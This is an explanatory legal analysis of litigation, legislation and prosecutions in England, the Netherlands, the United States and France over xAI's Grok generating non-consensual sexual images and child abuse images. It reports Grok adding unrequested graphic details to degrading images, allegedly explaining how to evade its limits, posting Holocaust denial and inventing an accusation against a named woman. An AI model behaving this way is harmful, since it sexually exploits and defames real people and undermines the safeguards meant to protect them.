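Asato, a Labour MP, wrote on X on 6 January that using AI to strip women without consent was sexual assault. From about 11 January, users used Grok to make such images of her, according to JURIST's *UK lawmaker suing Musk's xAI to stop Grok generating sexualized images* (2026). One video, made from a television interview she gave, shows a group of men assaulting her. According to her court filing, the video included details no user had asked for, such as the men pulling up her clothing.

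The MP Jess Asato sued X.AI LLC (xAI) in the High Court in June for breach of data protection law and misuse of private information, a civil wrong in English law. Her solicitor points out in Computer Weekly's *Lucie Audibert, solicitor in MP Jess Asato's Grok case* that the Online Safety Act gives victims no right to sue for breaches of it. Asato wants damages and a declaration that xAI acted unlawfully. She also wants the court to order xAI to delete every copy of the fake images of her, stop training on her data, and take "effective and permanent technical measures" so that Grok cannot make more.

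Her lawyers rely heavily on Grok's system prompt. According to GDN Online, they quote a line stating that the model had "no restrictions on adult sexual content or offensive content". They also cite the instruction to "assume good intent", which Virginia quotes in its own lawsuit. The prompt did include an instruction not to help users who were "clearly trying to engage in criminal activity". That was a poor safeguard in January because creating a fake intimate image of an adult did not become a crime in England until 6 February, although sharing one was already a crime.

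The prompt is better evidence for Asato's claim than for Virginia's accusation that xAI wanted such images, because Asato doesn't have to prove that anyone at xAI intended to degrade her. She has to show that xAI controlled the processing and had no lawful basis for it, or that its design lacked appropriate safeguards.

The company, now called SpaceXSI, filed its defence on 29 October. It says it removed the images that broke its terms, including a video of Asato being chloroformed. It argues that reasonable viewers would recognise the images it left up as "AI-generated, fictitious and implausible", so she has no reasonable expectation of privacy in them. On data protection, it says it "did not determine the content of the relevant users' prompts". It also says she is not entitled to the order. When Claims Journal described the defence on 20 November, the court had not ruled on either argument.

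Her lawyers say nobody has applied these laws to an AI developer in this way before. That seems right for England, and Slaughter and May's *Who answers for AI* also calls the rules untested on the outputs of generative AI. But the Amsterdam court had already applied the GDPR to xAI in March.

The order would be difficult to carry out for Asato alone. Grok would need a stored template of her face to recognise her in any photograph, and that template is itself sensitive data. Refusing sexual edits of every real person would be simpler and would protect everyone else.

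### Can an obvious fake be private?

SpaceXSI's privacy argument has some merit. Privacy law mostly protects facts that a person has kept from others, and an invented picture reveals no such facts. A viewer who knows that Grok made the image learns nothing from it about Asato's body or life.

In *McKennitt v Ash* (2006), the English Court of Appeal held that information can be private whether it is true or false. Audibert argues that an image made to look exactly like someone in order to degrade her is a misuse of her private information. SpaceXSI can reply that people might believe a false story in a book, whereas nobody would believe these pictures. A court could accept that reply for a crude cartoon but reject it for a lifelike video.

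By contrast, the EU's ban on fake intimate images covers an image with a credible face or body even if the scene is impossible. That rule doesn't bind English courts, but it reflects the harm better, because a colleague who knows the picture is fake has still seen the woman undressed in it.

Asato's data protection claim could succeed even if her privacy claim fails, because it doesn't require anyone to believe the picture is real. Grok made the assault video from genuine footage of her, which is plainly personal data. SpaceXSI's more important defence is therefore its denial that it controlled the processing.

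### Who controls the processing?

SpaceXSI's position resembles that of a company that rents out computer storage. Such a company normally follows its customers' instructions and doesn't decide what they store. In law, it is a processor and has fewer duties than a controller. If Grok's users were the only controllers, xAI would not have needed its own lawful basis for the pictures of Asato.

But the GDPR allows several controllers for the same processing. The user chooses the person and describes the picture. xAI decides which requests Grok fulfils, how it fills in what the user left out, and whether it publishes the result. Asato says the company has admitted that it "rewrote user requests to add its own graphic details" and published the results from an account it controls. If her description of the defence is accurate, SpaceXSI can hardly claim that it merely followed instructions. The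 standalone app is less clear-cut because it publishes nothing by default, though xAI still sets the rules on what it will make.

A December 2025 ruling by the EU's Court of Justice also weakens xAI's position in Europe. An anonymous advertiser had used a woman's photographs on Russmedia's Romanian classified-ads site and falsely presented her as offering sexual services. The court held that Russmedia was a controller too, and had to check before publishing such a sensitive advertisement that the person in it had placed it or explicitly consented. Russmedia only hosted the advertisement, whereas xAI's system also makes the picture. English courts may consider the ruling but don't have to follow it.

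Users can sometimes rely on an exemption for purely personal or household activity. Someone who keeps a fake image on his phone might qualify, but normally wouldn't if he posted it publicly. The exemption doesn't extend to xAI, because Recital 18 of the GDPR states that the law still applies to companies that provide the means for such personal processing. X Corp. and xAI made a similar argument in Canada, that users made the images for "personal" and "artistic" purposes, but the Commissioner rejected it.

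### Can these laws bind an American company?

Canada applies its privacy law to foreign companies with a "real and substantial connection" to the country. The Commissioner readily found this connection because X Corp. had about 8.8 million daily users there and both companies earned money from subscriptions. The GDPR also covers companies outside the EU that offer services to people inside it, and Article 79 lets people sue a controller where they live.

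The Amsterdam District Court's *Interim Judgement* (26 March 2026) concerns a case that Offlimits, a Dutch foundation that fights online sexual abuse, brought against X.AI LLC, X Corp. and XIUC. On 6 March the companies' lawyers wrote that their clients "categorically reject" any suggestion that Grok still allowed intimate images of real people without consent. Three days later, Offlimits used Grok to turn a photograph of a real man into a video of him undressing, and Grok did not check whether he had agreed.

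The judge accepted jurisdiction over X.AI LLC partly because its privacy policy named it as the controller for people in the Netherlands. He provisionally found that the video breached the GDPR. He also noted that the companies' defence was inconsistent, because they said that their measures made child abuse images impossible but also that no technical measure could guarantee complete compliance. For images of invented children, which may contain no personal data, Offlimits relied on ordinary Dutch tort law instead.

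The court prohibited xAI from generating images that undress people without their express consent, at least people living in the Netherlands. It also barred X Corp. and XIUC from offering Grok on X while Grok violates that ban or a parallel ban on child abuse images, and backed its orders with penalty payments. The ruling is interim, so a full trial could end differently, and it rests on a few examples rather than a measured failure rate.

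Collecting such penalties from an American company may require the help of an American court. The order against XIUC is easier to enforce, because XIUC is based in Dublin and EU countries generally enforce each other's civil judgments. An order against a provider that sells a standalone app from outside Europe, with no sister company there, would be much harder to enforce.

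## When is a provider liable for a chatbot's output in the United States?

The United States has no general data protection law like the GDPR, so a woman in the country whose photograph @Grok altered would rely mainly on state law. She could sue over the product's design, the company's negligence or the use of her likeness, and her state could sue over what the company told consumers. Companies usually defend such suits by citing the First Amendment and Section 230, a federal statute that protects online services from liability for other people's content. Section 230 probably doesn't cover most pictures a chatbot makes. The First Amendment protects most antisemitic text, but not sexual images of real children. In the damages suits over Grok, judges have so far dealt mostly with procedure, such as whether a case belongs in Texas.

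### Does Section 230 cover content that a chatbot makes?

Under Section 230, which Congress passed in 1996, a court may not treat an online service as the "publisher or speaker" of information that someone else provided. If a man uploads a fake nude of a colleague to X, she can sue him, but she generally can't sue X for hosting it. The statute defines the provider of content as anyone responsible "in whole or in part" for creating or developing it, so the same picture can have more than one provider.

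The main argument against protecting chatbots rests on that definition. When a man asks @Grok to undress a woman in a photograph, he supplies the photograph and the request, but Grok creates the undressed body, which is the harmful part. At a Supreme Court hearing in 2023, Justice Neil Gorsuch suggested that AI that writes poems or polemics goes beyond selecting other people's content and is not protected. Ron Wyden and Chris Cox, who wrote Section 230, have also said that it doesn't cover generative AI, but neither their remarks nor Gorsuch's bind courts.

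A provider can reply that the user chose the victim, supplied her photograph and asked for the unlawful change, while the chatbot was only a neutral tool. The leading case on such tools is *Fair Housing Council v. Roommates.com* (2008), about a website that matched roommates. The site required users to state their sex and whether they had children, and used the answers to match them, which allegedly broke housing law. A federal appeals court held that the site had no protection for those questions because it had materially contributed to the alleged illegality. But the site kept its protection for an open comments box where users could write whatever they liked.

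xAI could compare Grok's prompt to the comments box. The comparison is poor, because a comments box publishes the user's words unchanged, whereas Grok turns a short instruction into a realistic picture. If American plaintiffs can prove what Jess Asato alleges in London, that xAI rewrote users' requests to add graphic details, the company could hardly call Grok neutral. The defence is stronger when a user dictates a hateful sentence and asks a chatbot to repeat it.

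| What happened | Who supplied the harmful part | Is Section 230 likely to protect the company? |
|---|---|---|
| A user posts a fake nude on X that he made with another company's tool | The user | Yes, X is only the host |
| A user makes the picture in the Grok app and posts it on X | Grok, at the user's request | Probably yes for X's hosting; probably not for xAI's making of it |
| @Grok posts the altered picture itself | Grok, at the user's request | Probably not |
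| @Grok invents an accusation that nobody asked for | Grok | Very unlikely |

Courts have begun to apply the Roommates.com test to AI tools. *AI Tools May 'Disrobe' Meta Of Section 230 Shield, Judge Says* (Atkins, 2026) reports on a suit over advertisements on Meta's platforms for a fraudulent share scheme. In March 2026 a federal judge in California found a factual dispute over whether Meta's AI tools had materially contributed to the advertisements. That dispute still has to be resolved on the evidence, so Meta has not lost its Section 230 protection. But if a company can lose that protection because its tool helped someone else compose an advertisement, a company whose tool generates an entire image has a weaker claim to it.

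Plaintiffs can also avoid the question by suing over a product's design. In *Lemmon v. Snap* (2021), a federal appeals court let parents sue over a Snapchat filter that displayed users' speed and allegedly encouraged reckless driving, because the claim didn't depend on what anyone had posted. In February 2026, a California judge tentatively refused to dismiss the state's claims about TikTok's addictive features on Section 230 grounds, according to Bloomberg Law's *California’s TikTok Child Addiction Suit Gets Boost From Judge* (2026). A claim that xAI should have built a filter into Grok would be similar, although xAI could answer that the injury still came from particular pictures.

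### What a plaintiff has to prove

A plaintiff who gets past Section 230 still has to prove an ordinary claim to hold the provider liable. The requirements vary by state, and this table gives the usual ones.

| Claim | What the plaintiff must prove | Main difficulty in a case about Grok |
|---|---|---|
| Defective design | The product was unreasonably dangerous, usually because a safer design was feasible, and this caused an injury | Whether a chatbot is a product, and whether emotional harm is enough |
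| Negligence | The company owed a duty of care and breached it, which caused harm | Whether it owed a duty to a stranger in a photograph |
| Public nuisance | The company unreasonably interfered with a right that the whole public shares; a private plaintiff also needs a special injury | Whether harm to many individuals is harm to a shared right |
| Consumer deception | The company misled consumers about something that mattered to them | Whether its promises were specific enough to be false |
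| False light | The company publicly gave a highly offensive false impression of the plaintiff, usually knowingly or recklessly | Whether viewers would believe the picture |
| Appropriation of likeness | The company used the plaintiff's likeness for its own benefit without consent | Whether the company or only the user did so |

There is strong evidence that a safer design was possible. When Reuters tested Grok in January 2026, rival chatbots refused the requests that Grok usually granted, and Canada's Privacy Commissioner found that the companies could have built a safer tool at comparable cost. A design claim can succeed even if users broke the rules, because manufacturers normally have to guard against foreseeable misuse, and 404 Media had reported this misuse in May 2025. The woman in the photograph doesn't need to have used Grok to sue. California, for example, has let bystanders sue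 over defective products since 1969.

The type of injury is a bigger problem. Product liability grew out of cases about exploding bottles and faulty cars, and it traditionally requires bodily injury or property damage. But a sexual deepfake mostly causes distress, damaged relationships and lost work. Negligence law similarly limits claims for purely emotional harm, though many states make exceptions.

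The privacy claims fit the injury better. But SpaceXSI has argued in London that reasonable viewers would recognise pictures of Asato as fake, and the same argument would be a defence to a false light claim. An appropriation claim doesn't depend on whether anyone was fooled. It may also avoid Section 230 immunity, which doesn't extend to intellectual property claims, because some courts count the right to control one's likeness as intellectual property. The federal appeals court that covers California does not, and several of the Grok suits are in that state.

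Public nuisance is the most uncertain claim. It lets a city or state sue to stop widespread harm without proving each victim's case, but courts disagree on how far it applies to products. In 2021 Oklahoma's Supreme Court rejected a public nuisance claim over opioid painkillers, partly because nuisance law had not traditionally covered the sale of lawful products.

### Is a chatbot's output speech or a product?

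The most important ruling on this question came from the suit against Character.AI by Megan Garcia, whose 14-year-old son had died by suicide. The company asked the court to dismiss the case, arguing that the chatbot's words were speech under the First Amendment. In May 2025 Anne Conway, a federal judge in Florida, let most of the claims continue, including those for defective design, failure to warn, negligence and consumer deception.

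The judge said she was not prepared to hold, at that stage, that the chatbot's output was speech. She doubted whether words that a model strings together by calculating probabilities express anything in the way a person's words do. But she accepted that the company could rely on its users' right to receive speech, so a company could still raise the same defence later in a case.

Judge Conway treated the app as a product for claims about its defects, such as the lack of an age check, but not for claims about the ideas it expressed. In a suit over Grok, a missing check on whether a photograph shows a real person would be a defect in the app. A product claim over an answer that denies the Holocaust would be much weaker, because the answer, though false, expresses an idea.

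Defenders of the speech argument have a good reply to Judge Conway's doubt that chatbot output is speech. People choose a model's training material and write its instructions, and readers can learn from its answers as they do from a book. If output were never speech, a government could ban chatbot answers that criticise it. A court can accept that the output is speech and still hold Character.AI liable for the missing age check.

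The ruling binds no other court, and no appeals court reviewed it because the company settled in 2026. In September 2025, Senators Dick Durbin and Josh Hawley introduced the AI LEAD Act, which would define AI systems as products for liability purposes.

### Why the First Amendment separates antisemitic text from CSAM

The First Amendment has no general exception for hate speech. Under *Brandenburg v. Ohio* (1969), a government can punish advocacy of violence only if the speaker intends to produce imminent lawless action and is likely to succeed. Serious threats against particular people are also unprotected. Most of what Grok posted in July 2025 was neither incitement nor a threat. A state that fined xAI because Grok praised Hitler would therefore almost certainly lose in court, and so would a private plaintiff who sued over an insult to Jews in general.

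A false accusation against a named person can be defamation. Grok's claim that a woman called Steinberg had celebrated the deaths of children could qualify if it was false and identified a real person, and if xAI was at fault. Fault is hard to prove. In *Walters v. OpenAI*, ChatGPT had falsely accused a radio host of embezzling money. A Georgia court ruled for OpenAI in May 2025, partly because the company had warned users about errors and the one man who read the claim didn't believe it. xAI would have a harder time making these arguments about a public post that thousands of people read.

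In *New York v. Ferber* (1982), the Supreme Court held that the First Amendment lets states ban CSAM because making it requires the abuse of a child. The material's offensiveness had little to do with the decision. In *Ashcroft v. Free Speech Coalition* (2002), the court applied the same reasoning to strike down a ban on realistic images that involved no real child. It left in place a ban on altering pictures of identifiable children into sexual images, which can harm those children directly.

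A sexual image that Grok makes from a girl's school photograph therefore has very little constitutional protection. If the child is invented, the government must rely mainly on obscenity law, which also requires proof that the image is patently offensive and lacks serious value. Even then, a federal judge in Wisconsin held in February 2025 that a man could be prosecuted for making and distributing such AI-generated images, but not for privately possessing them at home. The government appealed.

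The Supreme Court has not declared intimate images of adults unprotected speech, so states have to justify laws that restrict them. In 2020 Minnesota's Supreme Court upheld a ban on sharing real intimate images without consent, finding that it served a compelling interest and was narrow enough. It is less clear whether a ban on generating fake ones is constitutional, because it restricts a tool before anyone has shared an image.

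### xAI's challenge to Minnesota's nudification law

Minnesota passed a law in May 2026 that prohibits website operators, software developers and others from letting users "nudify" an identifiable person. The law's definition of "nudify", which appears in the Minnesota Attorney General's Office's *Memorandum of Law in Opposition to X.AI’s Motion for a Preliminary Injunction* (2026), covers a realistic image that shows an intimate part not shown in the original. The state can seek up to $500,000 for each violation, and victims can sue for damages.

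xAI sued on 27 July, five days before the law took effect. TechSpot's *Elon Musk's xAI fails to block Minnesota law banning AI-generated nudify apps* sets out its objections. The company says the law could cover shirtless men, harmless swimwear and satire, and offers as an example an AI picture of two politicians as sumo wrestlers. It also calculates that 100,000 unlawful images would cost a company $50 billion, although that assumes the maximum penalty for every one.

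The complaint that the law is too broad has some merit. Minnesota took its definition of "intimate parts" from its sexual assault law, where the term includes the inner thigh, buttocks and breast. That definition makes sense for unwanted touching, but people often show some of these parts at the beach. The law may therefore cover many of the bikini pictures that the EU's ban excludes. This would protect more of Grok's victims, but it would also give xAI more examples of lawful speech that the law restricts. Minnesota responds that because xAI is challenging the whole law before anyone has enforced it, xAI must show that the law's unconstitutional applications outweigh its many proper ones.

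Minnesota also argues that any right to free speech here belongs to Grok's users, not to xAI. If Grok's pictures are xAI's own speech, the company has a direct First Amendment interest in them but can hardly claim under Section 230 that somebody else provided them. Treating them as the users' speech fits Section 230 better but leaves xAI defending other people's rights. xAI can still argue, as its complaint does, that the law restricts its tools for expression. In a damages suit, however, it would have to explain why a picture comes from Grok under the First Amendment but from the user under Section 230.

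On 4 September Judge Donovan Frank refused to suspend Minnesota's AI nudification law. He found that xAI had not shown irreparable harm and had waited nearly three months to sue. *Judge again denies X.AI’s attempt to block Minnesota’s AI nudification ban* (2026), from the Minnesota Attorney General's Office, quotes his finding that the balance of harms "tips steeply in favor of the State". MLex's *xAI loses bid to block Minnesota's AI nudification law* (2026) notes that he didn't decide whether the law violated the First Amendment. The US Justice Department had supported xAI, according to Raw Story's *Elon Musk suffers setback in crusade to take on law* (2026).

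xAI had already changed Grok in Minnesota by then, Ticong (2026) reports in *Minnesota’s AI ‘Nudification’ Law Already Changed Grok*. This is a useful fact for plaintiffs elsewhere, because it shows that xAI can tighten its safeguards for a single state within weeks when it faces large penalties.

On 2 October the federal appeals court for the region put the law on hold while xAI appeals. Bot Mutiny's *Appeals Court Pauses Minnesota's AI Nudification Ban as xAI Appeals* (2026) describes the order as a single sentence without reasons. Courts normally grant such a pause only to a party with a good chance of winning, so the order is a bad sign for Minnesota. But it doesn't show whether the judges objected to the definition, the penalties or the idea of regulating the tool at all. The same court upheld a federal ban on altered sexual images of identifiable children in 2014, so a narrower law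 could well survive.

### The suits over Grok

Individuals, families, a city and several states have sued Musk's companies over Grok's sexual images. The main cases are below.

| Who sued | Where and when | Main complaint | Latest reported step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ashley St. Clair | New York, January 2026 | Sexual images of her, some made from childhood pictures | In July a judge refused to delay the case's transfer to Texas |
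| Four people under pseudonyms, for a proposed class | Federal court in San José, January | Failure to build safeguards against non-consensual images | In September a judge refused to pause the case or move it to Texas |
| Three Tennessee teenagers, for a proposed class | Federal court in San José, March | CSAM made from their photographs | A new complaint in July named five children |
| City of Baltimore | March | Breach of consumer protection rules | Filed |
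| Two Arkansas families | Federal court in Arkansas, July | CSAM made of daughters under 15 | Filed |
| An abuse survivor, for a proposed class | Federal court in California, August | Reuse of abusive outputs to train Grok | Filed |
| Oregon and Virginia, separately | 23 November | Deceiving consumers about safety | Filed |

New Mexico followed on 1 December, and Amani Al-Khatahtbeh has brought her own case. California opened an investigation in January 2026 into whether xAI broke state law.

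St. Clair, an influencer who has a child with Musk, sued xAI on 15 January. Her lawyers called Grok an unsafe product and a public nuisance. A New York judge declined to issue an immediate order against xAI and asked why the case should not go to Texas (Mealey's, *Federal Judge Wants Transfer, Injunction Bids Explained After X.AI's Removal*, 2026). The judge later refused to delay the transfer, which St. Clair had already asked an appeals court to stop (Mealey's, *Federal Judge Won't Stay Transfer Of Case Targeting Grok's Sexual Images*, 2026).

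xAI also sued St. Clair. It says that she broke its terms of service by suing in New York, and in August it asked a Texas court to keep that case alive, according to Law360's *X.AI Says Suit Against Mother Of Musk's Child Should Go On*. She calls it "jurisdictional bullying". Whatever the contract says, a person who complains about a sexual image made from her childhood picture now has to defend a second lawsuit, which is likely to discourage people with less money.

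Whether users must sue in Texas is also central to the January class action. KQED's *Elon Musk’s AI Company Asks San José to Halt Lawsuit* reports that X has required users to sue in northern Texas since November 2024. xAI says three of the plaintiffs accepted this requirement by twice clicking "Got it" on a notice and continuing to use their accounts. Their lawyers reply that xAI has produced no screenshot of what each plaintiff saw when signing up. Eric Goldman, a law professor at Santa Clara University, calls X's choice of court "judge shopping".

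Judge P. Casey Pitts sided with the plaintiffs, according to Law360's *Grok-Maker Can't Get Deepfake Suit Paused Or Transferred*. He also let them keep their pseudonyms. PPC Land reported that another San José judge reached a similar result on 13 August in a privacy case about Grok. She found that the sign-up page and chat screen had not given a user clear enough notice of the terms.

The fourth plaintiff's claim in the class action shows the limits of any such contract. She is not alleged to be an X user. She says her father used Grok to alter pictures of her as a minor, and she learned of his arrest on charges related to CSAM in February. The pictures never appeared on X. She therefore had no post to report and no terms to accept, and xAI cannot say it merely hosted what her father published.

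The suit by the Tennessee teenagers also concerns people who gave their pictures to someone other than xAI. Harrison Dupré reports that abusers used school yearbook and homecoming photographs. Law360's *XAI Trained Grok On Child Sex Abuse Images, Survivor Says* describes a more unusual allegation in the new class action from August, that xAI reuses abusive outputs as training data. If the plaintiff can prove this, xAI could not blame users for it, because the company chooses what to train on.

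### Why the states chose consumer protection law

*Two states sue SpaceX over sexually explicit Grok deepfakes* (Chen, 2026) reports that Oregon and Virginia based their cases on consumer protection law. These laws let a state sue over a company's own statements. Section 230 is a poor defence against such claims because the statements are not information from another party. Deceptive advertising also gets little First Amendment protection, and a state generally doesn't have to prove that any particular person was injured.

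According to The Record's *State AGs sue SpaceX for Grok chatbot's generation of non-consensual sexual images* (2026), the company said it had tools to stop CSAM and non-consensual images and "zero tolerance" for child sexual exploitation. The states say this was false, and that Grok can still make such images and even tells users how to evade its limits. A phrase such as "zero tolerance" may be too vague to prove false, but a claim that a particular filter works is easier to test. Journalists' tests in January 2026 contradicted some of what X had announced.

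The states want civil penalties, the return of illegal profits and court orders against the practices. These remedies could change Grok for everyone, but they would not necessarily compensate the women in the pictures, who may never have read or relied on anything xAI said about its safeguards.

xAI blames users who evaded its filters, and it has begun to sue some of them. In its appeal over the Minnesota law, it said that Grok Imagine has "rigorous protections", according to MPR News' *U.S. appeals court blocks Minnesota law barring 'nudified' photos in XAI lawsuit* (2026). It also says that in 2026 it suspended 52,222 accounts and sent 73,604 reports to the National Center for Missing & Exploited Children, which led to at least 244 arrests.

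Those numbers are evidence that xAI acts against offenders after it finds them, but not that Grok was safely designed. Plaintiffs could use them to help prove that xAI knew how common the misuse was. The total is also less impressive because the centre had earlier complained that most of xAI's reports on AI-generated material lacked key information.

Minnesota's brief, citing WIRED, says SpaceX set aside more than half a billion dollars for possible losses from "these and other claims", and warned investors in its filing for a stock market listing that Grok's "Spicy" and "Unhinged" modes were risks. Under American accounting rules, a company normally records a sum like this when it considers a loss probable and can estimate it. But the sum covers other disputes too, so it's unclear from the figure how much SpaceX expects to pay over Grok's images. Setting the money aside also isn't an admission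 of liability, since companies often settle claims they think they could win.

### What the Take It Down Act covers

The Take It Down Act, which became law on 19 May 2025, is the main federal statute written for this kind of abuse. Its first part makes it a crime to knowingly publish an intimate image of an identifiable person without consent, including a "digital forgery" made with AI. If the person is an adult, publication is a crime only if it causes harm or is intended to, and the image is not a matter of public concern. The maximum sentence is two years in prison for an image of an adult and three for an image of a minor. Threatening to publish such an image is also a crime.

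The definition of a digital forgery is narrow. An image of an adult counts as intimate only if it shows uncovered private parts or sexual conduct, so most bikini pictures don't qualify. A forgery must also be indistinguishable to a reasonable person from an authentic picture. If SpaceXSI is right that viewers would find the pictures of Asato implausible, similar pictures of an American politician would not be digital forgeries.

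The second part, in force since 19 May 2026, requires platforms to remove such images within 48 hours of a valid request from the person shown. They must also make reasonable efforts to remove identical copies they know about. The duty applies mainly to public services that exist for sharing users' content. X is plainly covered, so it must remove a reported picture whether a user or @Grok posted it. A chatbot app that returns a picture only to the person who asked for it probably isn't covered. Grok's website is less clear, because WIRED found sexual deepfakes there that anyone could open.

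The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) enforces the removal duty and can seek more than $50,000 for each violation. The Act doesn't let victims sue. The duty is only about six months old and the FTC normally keeps its investigations confidential, so outsiders can't easily judge how well platforms comply. According to The Record, the states say that before the deadline, nearly 30% of the images of children identified by the Center for Countering Digital Hate were still on X a week or more after someone had flagged them, and that many remained available at separate addresses even after X removed the posts.

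Civil liberties groups object that the Act is open to abuse, because a platform facing a penalty will remove a lawful picture rather than investigate a false complaint. The Act protects platforms that remove too much in good faith and gives the person who posted the picture no right of appeal. The danger of wrongful removal is greatest for news and political satire, and smaller for a realistic nude, where a mistaken removal usually does little harm.

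The Act's main weakness is that it applies only once somebody publishes an image. It does not require Grok to refuse a request, and a man who generates a nude of a colleague and keeps it on his phone does not commit the new offence. At the rate the Center estimated for January, Grok could have publicly posted about 547,000 sexualised images within the 48 hours allowed for removing the first one.

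A victim also has to know that an image exists to request its removal. Three women told Minnesota's legislature that a man they had trusted for years had made fake sexual images of them and dozens of others. One of them, Jessica Guistolise, said he had used a family photograph from her private Facebook account. She still doesn't know where the images are, so she can't identify every platform that would have to remove them. Minnesota's law would instead have required the tool's maker to stop him from generating the images, but the state can't enforce it while xAI appeals.

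## When do prosecutors pursue the company, its managers or the user?

Users are the easiest to prosecute, because a request for an illegal picture is good evidence of what the person wanted. To convict a provider or its managers, prosecutors usually have to show that somebody in charge knowingly helped commit the crime. French prosecutors are trying to show this about X, xAI and Elon Musk. xAI blames the people who type the requests, and in July 2026 it sued one of them.

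### How the French case against X grew

The French case began on 12 January 2025, when the Paris prosecutor's office received two reports about X's algorithms. One came from Éric Bothorel, a member of parliament from President Macron's party, who alleged that changes to the algorithm had narrowed the range of opinions on the site (Hendrix 2026, *Tracking the Paris Prosecutor's Investigation into Elon Musk's X*). The other came from a cybersecurity director in the French public administration. In July 2025 the chief Paris prosecutor, Beccuau (2025), announced that the gendarmerie, a national police force, would investigate both the company and individuals.

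Prosecutors added Grok's Auschwitz post to their investigation that November and its sexual deepfakes in January 2026. On 3 February investigators searched X's Paris office. Beccuau (2026) announced the same day that her office had summoned Musk and Linda Yaccarino, X's chief executive until July 2025, to voluntary interviews on 20 April. She called the approach "constructive" and invited them to explain how X would comply with French law, but neither attended the interviews.

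On 6 May the prosecutor's office passed the case to investigating judges, who run complex criminal inquiries in France. Beccuau (2026) asked them to place Musk, Yaccarino and three companies, including X Corp. and xAI, under formal investigation. Her statement lists nine suspected offences.

| Subject | Suspected offences | In the case since |
|---|---|---|
| Algorithms | Falsifying the operation of a data-processing system; fraudulently extracting data | July 2025 |
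| Holocaust denial | Denying a crime against humanity, "facilitated" by Grok | November 2025 |
| Sexual deepfakes | Distributing AI-made sexual content that shows a person without consent | January 2026 |
| Child abuse images | Complicity in possessing and distributing them | February 2026 at the latest |
| The platform itself | Running an online platform to enable illicit transactions | February 2026 at the latest |
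| Personal data and messages | Collecting data unlawfully; processing it without proper security; breaching the secrecy of correspondence | May 2026 |

The judges need serious or consistent evidence that a person took part in an offence to place them under formal investigation, and they can still drop the case afterwards. Reuters' *Paris public prosecutor opens judicial investigation into Elon Musk and X* (2026) explained that if Musk ignores the judges' summons, they can issue a warrant that has the same effect as placing him under formal investigation.

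In late August Johanna Brousse, the head of the prosecutor's cybercrime section, was still calling for Musk to be placed under formal investigation, in a book due out on 2 September (Noude, 2026, in *Elon Musk*). This suggests that the judges had not yet agreed.

### What prosecutors must prove

Under Article 121-2 of the French Penal Code, a company is guilty only of offences that its "organs or representatives" committed on its behalf. The Constitutional Council's *Commentaire Décision n° 2020-865 QPC du 19 novembre 2020* describes this as liability by reflection, because the company's guilt depends on a person's. Courts expect prosecutors to identify that person, according to Soulier Avocats' *La nécessaire identification de l’organe ou du représentant*. Proving that Grok's filters were poor would therefore not be enough to convict xAI. Prosecutors would have to connect the offence to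 somebody with authority to act for the company, which gives them a reason to pursue Musk and Yaccarino even if they mainly want to change X.

Prosecutors summoned Musk and Yaccarino as X's managers in law and in fact. A manager in fact is someone who runs a company, whatever their formal title. The law firm DDG, in *Raid on X's French Offices and Summons of Elon Musk* (2026), expects prosecutors to examine what part senior managers played in technical and strategic decisions. Musk wrote in July 2025 that he had spent hours working on Grok's system prompt, which is some evidence of his involvement. The case against Yaccarino over Grok looks weaker because she left months before the Auschwitz post and the "Edit Image" button appeared, although users were already getting Grok to undress women while she ran X.

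The suspected offence for the child abuse images is complicity. The Penal Code, as reproduced by the educational publisher Nathan, defines an accomplice as someone who "knowingly" makes an offence easier by helping or assisting. Prosecutors must therefore show that somebody else committed an offence and that the suspect knowingly helped.

The outcome will probably depend on what Musk and X knew. Quartz (2026) reports allegations that they were aware of what people were doing with Grok. In Canada, the companies have admitted that they knew about the sexual images by 28 December, 11 days before the main restrictions. A prosecutor could argue that leaving the tool running during those days was knowing assistance. X could answer that its staff were working on a fix, and that knowing about sexual images in general does not mean it knew about images of children.

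An accomplice doesn't have to want the crime to happen. In 2021 France's highest court ruled in a case against the cement company Lafarge, which had allegedly paid armed groups in Syria to keep a factory open. The court held that a company can be an accomplice to crimes against humanity if it knows about them and makes them easier, even if its only aim is to carry on business. If judges apply the same reasoning to X, a commercial motive will not be a defence.

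Foreseeability alone is a much weaker basis for prosecution. French law requires intent for serious offences unless a statute says that carelessness is enough, as it does for causing death or injury. In those cases, a manager who caused the harm only indirectly can be guilty if he exposed others to a particularly serious risk that he "could not have been unaware of". The deepfake and child abuse offences require intent, so xAI's early assessment that Grok might produce sexual deepfakes shows that the company foresaw the danger but doesn't prove a crime. DDG writes more broadly that executives can be liable for omissions and organisational failures. That is a fair description of offences that punish a failure to act, but it doesn't fit complicity well, because complicity normally requires active help.

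The Holocaust denial charge has a different difficulty. Grok wrote the false claim itself, and a chatbot can't be guilty of a crime, so there may be no offender for X to have assisted. Prosecutors would instead have to treat the company or a manager as the publisher of a reply that nobody at the company had read. That would be easier with the deepfakes that the @Grok account posted, because by January managers knew what the account was publishing.

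In June the Paris prosecutor's office sent the suspected operator of CFake, a website whose business was sexual deepfakes, for trial (Parquet de Paris, 2026). The site held more than 300,000 images and 7,000 videos of about 14,000 people. This case is simpler than the one against X because prosecutors can infer what the operator knew from the nature of the site, without internal emails. They can't draw the same inference about X's managers, because X has hundreds of millions of users and mostly lawful content, so they need evidence of what particular managers decided.

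In the CFake case, running a platform for illicit transactions carries up to seven years in prison and a €500,000 fine, and distributing a sexual deepfake online carries up to three years and €75,000. Companies face up to five times the fine for an individual, or €375,000 for the deepfake offence. For a large company, that is small compared with the EU's fines of up to 7% of worldwide turnover, but a criminal case can also send managers to prison.

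Paris prosecutors have used that threat before. In August 2024, French police arrested Pavel Durov, the founder of the messaging app Telegram, as part of an investigation into 12 suspected offences. *Décryptage des récentes poursuites à l'encontre du fondateur de la messagerie TELEGRAM* (Dufourq, 2024) analyses these offences. Within a month, Telegram announced that it would give authorities the phone numbers and internet addresses of criminal suspects in response to valid requests. The arrest probably contributed to that change, but it is not a precedent for convicting a manager, because the charges against Durov are only allegations.

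### The share-price theory and X's reply

In March the Paris prosecutor's office also told the US Justice Department and the Securities and Exchange Commission, which regulates American financial markets, that it suspected the controversy over Grok's deepfakes may have been "deliberately orchestrated". The suspected aim was to raise the value of X and xAI before a stock market listing planned for June (Petrequin, 2026, *French prosecutors summon Elon Musk over X’s alleged “complicity”*).

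There is little public evidence for this theory. Musk praised X's growth while the images were spreading, and Virginia's lawsuit alleges that his companies saw sexualised images as a market opportunity (Le Fil IA's *Des États américains poursuivent SpaceX en justice à propos des deepfakes*, 2026). But the scandal also brought national blocks, lawsuits and a warning to investors, so provoking it would have been a risky way to raise a company's value. None of the nine French charges concerns market manipulation. If internal messages supported the theory, they would show that managers wanted the images, which is much worse than tolerating them.

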